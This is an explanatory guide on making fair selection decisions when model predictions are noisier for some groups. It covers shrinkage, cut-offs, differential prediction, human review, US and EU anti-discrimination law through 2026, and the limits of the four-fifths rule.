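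## Make decisions when predictions are less certain for one group

Even after an organisation has improved its model and collected more data, its predictions are usually still less accurate for some groups. It typically makes decisions by selecting everyone whose prediction is above a cut-off. If one group's predictions are noisier, using the same cut-off for everyone can lead the organisation to select two equally good groups at different rates.

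### How noise changes who gets selected

Suppose two groups of applicants are the same size, and true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Each applicant's score equals true quality plus random error, which has a variance of 0.25 in the low-noise group and 1 in the high-noise group.

An organisation that knows this can shrink the scores towards the mean, as in the earlier model of a mortgage lender. It multiplies each score by 1/(1 + noise variance), which is 0.8 in the low-noise group and 0.5 in the high-noise group. A score of 1.5 therefore predicts a quality of 1.2 in the low-noise group and 0.75 in the high-noise group. The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.89 in the low-noise group and 0.71 in the high-noise group.

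| Rule | Low-noise group selected | High-noise group selected |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk predictions, cut-off of 1 | 13% | 8% |
| Shrunk predictions, cut-off of −1 | 87% | 92% |
| Raw scores, cut-off of 1.5 | 9% | 14% |

Shrinking predictions leaves fewer people in the high-noise group with very high or very low predictions. A selective organisation therefore picks fewer people from that group, while a lenient one picks more. If the selective organisation uses raw scores instead, it picks more people from the high-noise group, because noise pushes more of them above the high cut-off by luck.

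The gap between the groups is larger among good applicants than in the overall selection rates. Among people whose true quality is above 1, the shrunk predictions with a cut-off of 1 select 64% of the low-noise group and 33% of the high-noise group. With a cut-off of −1, the errors favour the high-noise group, because the rule selects 67% of the high-noise group and 36% of the low-noise group among people whose true quality is below −1.

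A real model may or may not shrink predictions by the right amount for each group. A pooled model that uses only the score would multiply everyone's score by the same number, about 0.62 here. This wouldn't change the order of applicants, so the model would select the same people as the raw scores. Analysts can detect this uniform shrinkage by computing the calibration slope in each group, which would be 1 in both if predictions were properly shrunk. Here, it would be 1.3 in the low-noise group, whose predictions are too moderate, and 0.8 in the high-noise group, whose predictions are too extreme.

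### Statistical discrimination

Economists call unequal treatment statistical discrimination when it arises because decision-makers have imperfect information about individuals, even if they have no prejudice. In Edmund Phelps's model from the 1970s, employers see a noisy signal of each worker's productivity and pay what they expect the worker to produce. Among workers with high signals, those from the less precisely measured group earn less. In Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain's 1977 model, an employer who treats people with equal expected ability equally can still treat people with equal true ability unequally.

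Emelianov, Gast and colleagues compare the example's two ways of choosing people in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. One decision-maker ignores group membership and picks the applicants with the highest raw scores. The other knows how noisy the scores are in each group and picks the applicants with the highest expected quality. The researchers prove that when the groups differ only in noise, the two decision-makers under-select opposite groups, and that both patterns reverse when the organisation selects more than half of all applicants.

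They then require the selection rate in each group to be at least some fraction of the rate in the other. With raw scores, this requirement never lowers the average quality of the people selected, and requiring equal rates raises it. With correctly shrunk predictions, the requirement cannot raise average quality and may lower it, but they prove a limit on how much. The table applies their result to the example, with the organisation selecting the same total number of people each time.

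| How the organisation chooses | Low-noise group selected | High-noise group selected | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 9% | 14% | 1.31 |
| Best raw scores in each group, equal rates | 12% | 12% | 1.34 |
| Highest shrunk predictions | 14% | 9% | 1.36 |

Equal rates therefore do better than raw scores and nearly as well as the best possible choice. But in this example, switching to equal rates gives the high-noise group fewer places if the organisation was using raw scores, and more if it was using shrunk predictions. Emelianov and colleagues advise policymakers to find out which kind of decision-maker they are dealing with before imposing equal rates.

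### Groups with lower average outcomes

The example assumed that the groups were equally good. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) examines what it takes for groups with different average outcomes to have the same true positive rate, when the rate would otherwise be lower for the group with the lower average.

Theorem 1 covers any yes-or-no decision that makes some mistakes of each kind in both groups. If the lower group's true positive rate is at least as high as the other's, at least one of these conditions must hold:

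- The lower group's share of the people selected is larger than its share of the people who would succeed.
- Decisions about the lower group are more accurate. Selected members succeed at least as often as those from the higher group, and rejected members would have failed more often.

The proof starts from an identity:

true positive rate = (success rate among those selected) × (share of the group selected)/(share of the group who would succeed).

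Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for loans, and 600 in the higher group and 400 in the lower group would repay. The lender approves applicants in proportion to those numbers, 450 from the higher group and 300 from the lower group. If 80% of the approved applicants in each group repay, the true positive rate is 60% for both. Among rejected applicants, 56% of the higher group and 77% of the lower group would have defaulted, so the accuracy condition holds.

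Suppose the lender predicts less well for the lower group, and only 70% of its approved members repay. Its true positive rate falls to 52.5%. To bring it back to 60%, the lender would have to approve about 343 people from the lower group, even if their repayment rate stayed at 70%. The group would then make up 43% of approvals but 40% of the people who would repay.

Leaving group membership out of the model does not avoid the problem. In a version with normally distributed ability, Reich assumes that financial details explain the whole average difference between the groups, so adding group membership would not change any prediction. A person with true ability a then has an average score of

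(1 − γ)μ + γa,

where μ is the group's mean ability and γ is the share of the variation in ability that the scores capture. In one of the paper's settings, the means are 0 and −1 and γ is 0.5. Someone with an ability of 2 scores 1 on average in the higher group and 0.5 in the lower one. If everyone with an ability above 0 would repay, and the lender approves scores above 1, it approves 29% of the higher group's creditworthy members and only 9% of the lower group's. Raising γ to 0.8 for the lower group alone increases its rate to 23%.

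A rarely selected group may have both lower average outcomes and less accurate predictions. Its capable members will then be approved less often than other capable people unless the organisation over-represents the group or predicts more accurately for it. But an organisation that sees outcomes only for the people it approves doesn't know what share of each group would succeed, so it must estimate those shares before it can tell which group the theorem treats as the lower one.

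### Choosing the cut-offs

If predictions are calibrated within each group, using the same cut-off for everyone gives the highest average quality for a given number of places. It also treats people with the same prediction alike. However, it misses capable people more often in the group whose predictions are less certain.

A lower cut-off for that group can equalise the true positive rates. The table uses the two equally good groups from earlier, and "strong" means a true quality above 1.

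| | Low-noise group, cut-off of 1 | High-noise group, cut-off of 1 | High-noise group, cut-off of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group selected | 13% | 8% | 22% |
| Strong people selected | 64% | 33% | 64% |
| Other people selected | 4% | 3% | 14% |
| Strong people among those selected | 78% | 66% | 47% |

To equalise true positive rates, the organisation must select nearly three times as many people from the high-noise group, and more than half of them are not strong. The groups' false positive rates also diverge, to 4% and 14%. No pair of cut-offs can equalise both error rates, because every cut-off separates strong people from others better in the low-noise group. The organisation could match both rates only by making some decisions about the low-noise group at random, which would harm that group's strong members without helping anyone in the high-noise group.

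Such a cut-off is also hard to set for a rarely selected group. Few of its members have recorded successes and, as in the earlier lending example, those who do may be stronger than the group's other good applicants.

Reich used a US Census survey to compare two remedies: lowering a group's cut-off and giving the model more information about that group. The model used people's assets, debts and income to predict whether they had paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later, in 2016. About 93% of people educated beyond high school had paid, compared with 89% of others. The less-educated group had the lower true positive rate at every cut-off. The first remedy lowered this group's cut-off until the rates matched. The second, called "affirmative information", kept a common cut-off and gave the model many more details about the less-educated group, which reduced the squared error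 from 0.098 to 0.092.

At a fixed cut-off, the lower threshold helped the less-educated group more than better information did, but better information led to a larger share of the simulated loans being repaid. The result changed when a profit-seeking lender could reset its cut-offs in response. Using separate cut-offs to equalise the groups' true positive rates then lowered the better-educated group's rate and raised the less-educated group's only modestly. Better information usually raised the less-educated group's rate more, and left the better-educated group's rate about the same.

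The exception was a lender with a low cut-off. More information spreads predictions out, and when most people are above the cut-off, that pushes some of them below it. The simulation also ignores the cost of collecting data. A real lender might be unable or unwilling to use some of the added details, such as food insecurity and use of social programmes. And the survey recorded everyone's outcomes, whereas a lender would have them only for past borrowers.

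### Adjusted scores and differential prediction

An organisation that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions can adjust its scores to reduce the gap in selection rates. Many methods do this while training the model. Personnel psychologists object that the same adjusted score then predicts different job performance in different groups. They call this differential prediction, or predictive bias, and test for it by regressing job performance on the score, group membership and the interaction between them. If group membership or the interaction helps to predict performance, the score is biased.

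Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, prove that the best trade-off between performance and equal selection rates comes from ranking people by

expected performance + λ × (probability of belonging to the minority group),

where the model infers the probability from a person's other details, and λ is larger when the organisation demands more equal rates. Suppose λ is 0.5. Candidate A has an expected performance of 1.0 and details that suggest a 10% chance of belonging to the minority, so A's adjusted score is 1.05. Candidate B has an expected performance of 0.8 and a 60% chance, which gives 1.10. B now ranks above A. If A does belong to the minority, the adjustment has hurt someone it was meant to help.

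The added term is larger, on average, for minority candidates, so differential prediction follows almost automatically unless the unadjusted model already met the target or the details are unrelated to group membership. For example, if an employer adjusts scores so that two groups have the same average when their average performance differs, a single regression line must overpredict performance for the lower-performing group.

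Zhang and colleagues tested this in 4,320 simulation runs with five common predictors, including cognitive ability and a structured interview. Adding race and its interaction with the score significantly improved predictions of performance in 90% of the runs. In one setting, raising the required ratio of selection rates from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the correlation between scores and performance from 0.48 to 0.37. At 0.7, the adjusted model rejected more than 20% of the minority candidates whom the plain model would have selected. They also found differential prediction in a Fortune 500 company's test data, where the groups had similar average performance.

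One reply is that the adjusted score is a decision rule and should not be judged as a prediction. An employer can use the unadjusted prediction to forecast performance and the adjusted score only to rank candidates. The employer can then see how much the adjustment lowers performance, and managers do not mistake the adjusted score for a forecast. Keeping the two scores separate does not help the minority candidates whom the adjustment displaces.

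The proof assumes that the training sample is large and represents the applicants, and that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. If outcomes are recorded only for people who were hired, or if performance ratings are prejudiced, the unadjusted predictions may already be biased, and an adjustment could either reduce that bias or add to it. In the simulations, race and its interaction explained an average of only 2.6% more of the variation in performance. The theorem shows that differential prediction will occur but not how large it will be, so an employer still has to measure how much its own adjustment causes.

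### Sending uncertain cases to people

Organisations can also use the model's predictions to decide clear cases and ask staff to review uncertain ones. Whom this helps depends on how the organisation defines an uncertain case.

In the two-group example, if staff reviewed everyone with a prediction between 0.7 and 1.3, they would review 14% of the low-noise group and 13% of the high-noise group. That rule selects people by how close their prediction is to the cut-off and ignores how reliable the prediction is. If staff instead reviewed everyone whose chance of being strong is between 25% and 75%, they would review 14% of the low-noise group and 21% of the high-noise group.

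If these reviewers could identify strong people perfectly, the share of strong people selected would rise from 64% to 84% in the low-noise group and from 33% to 67% in the high-noise group. This would nearly halve the gap, but a third of the strong people in the high-noise group would still be rejected because their predictions were too low to qualify for review.

Real reviewers would do worse. They help only if they get information the model lacks, for example from a work sample or a call to a referee. If they read the same file, they may replace the model's errors with their own. Reviewers should also record what they learn. Otherwise, the next round of training data will reflect selection decisions based on information missing from the data. A useful trial would assign borderline cases at random to review or to the model alone, then compare the outcomes of the people selected.

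### Group membership in US law

US employers cannot lawfully use many of these options. Section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Congress added in 1991, forbids them to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear whether every model's output counts as a "test", but Title VII also forbids intentional discrimination in general. Raghavan and Kim note in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that legal scholars disagree about models that use demographic details, and that developers' fear of liability limits the use of such models in practice.

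The same concern applies to shrinking scores by a different amount for each racial group, even though this can make predictions more accurate. A safer alternative is to shrink each person's score according to how much information their file contains, measured for example by the number of previous jobs it lists. This does not use group membership directly, but it can still affect groups unequally.

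An employer that changes how it selects people after seeing results by race also takes a legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable. It is therefore safer to compare models before using any of them on real applicants.

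Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, similarly forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it but may not count it against applicants aged 62 or over. Outside mortgage lending, the regulation generally stops lenders from asking about race, so many must estimate it before they can measure an accuracy gap.

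Colleges cannot set separate cut-offs by race either. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

### Sensitive data in EU law

The EU's AI Act treats many systems for recruitment, college admission and consumer credit scoring as high-risk. Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

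The permission covers testing and correcting a system, but not setting cut-offs by ethnicity. Organisations don't need it to compare men and women, because sex is not in the EU's special categories of data. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so an organisation should check the current consolidated text before relying on these conditions.

### Disparate impact since 2025

A US employer can break the law without using group membership at all. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court adopted in 1971 and Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, a claim has three steps:

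1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An accuracy gap can matter at each step. It can create the disparity, as in the two-group example, and it can weaken the employer's evidence that the model predicts performance. A more accurate model might be the alternative.

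The federal government has retreated from enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give it low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, including most colleges. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to end lenders' disparate-impact liability under Regulation B, so lenders should check that regulation's current wording.

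The largest change for employers came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, a disparity should create liability only when it points to likely intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and SAT scores would be presumed job-related.

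The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures explain how to validate a test that selects groups at different rates. The Office of Legal Counsel objected that, under the guidelines, a study relating scores to job performance must meet 34 "essential" documentation requirements. One covers statistical adjustments, including corrections for range restriction. Under the office's reading, few employers would need such a study.

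The EEOC then planned to withdraw the guidelines through a final rule scheduled for November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027 (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). The proposal went to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In July, the commission also voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026).

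The statute remains in force. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims can still be brought despite the opinion. Courts may also keep using the guidelines' validation principles after the EEOC withdraws the guidelines. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the legal question for any screening tool, including an AI system, is still whether it measures what the job requires. Some states and cities have added their own rules, such as mandatory bias audits of automated hiring tools. An employer should therefore keep its validation records and applicant data, which it would need to defend itself against such claims.

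### The four-fifths rule with few applicants

The four-fifths rule also comes from the Uniform Guidelines. It is a rule of thumb under which federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Software developers often use it as a test of legal compliance, but Raghavan and Kim stress that it has never been a legal rule. Courts have found disparate impact when the ratio was above four-fifths and have dismissed lower ratios when samples were small.

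In one example, two firms each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the smaller firm hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would indicate a disparity against men instead. Fisher's exact test, which courts have used in place of the rule, gives a p-value of 1 for the smaller firm and about 0.14 for the larger one. So even with 100 applicants of each sex, this difference in hiring rates is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

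Chance alone often produces a ratio below four-fifths. If 10 men and 10 women each have a 30% chance of being hired, one sex's hiring rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about three times in four. The next table uses an interview rate of 5%, close to that of the Fortune 500 firm described earlier, and compares a small group with one so large that its rate is almost exactly 5%.

| Applicants in the small group | Chance of failing the rule when the true rates are equal | Chance of passing when the small group's true rate is 3% |
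|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 46% |
| 100 | 26% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 4% |

The ratio also depends on how selective the organisation is. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the rule even though the gap is half a percentage point, while an employer that hires 90% and 73% passes with a gap of 17 points.

The rule does not measure accuracy. An employer that hired by lottery would usually pass it if there were enough applicants. The shrunk predictions in the two-group example fail it with a ratio of 0.6, even though the groups are equally good. The same predictions pass at the lenient cut-off, with a ratio of 0.94. Developers who remove details from a model until it passes may therefore make its predictions worse for the group they want to protect. Raghavan and Kim recommend using the outcomes available during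 development to test more than selection rates. For a small group, that means reporting the selection ratio with an interval, along with the group's true positive rate and calibration.
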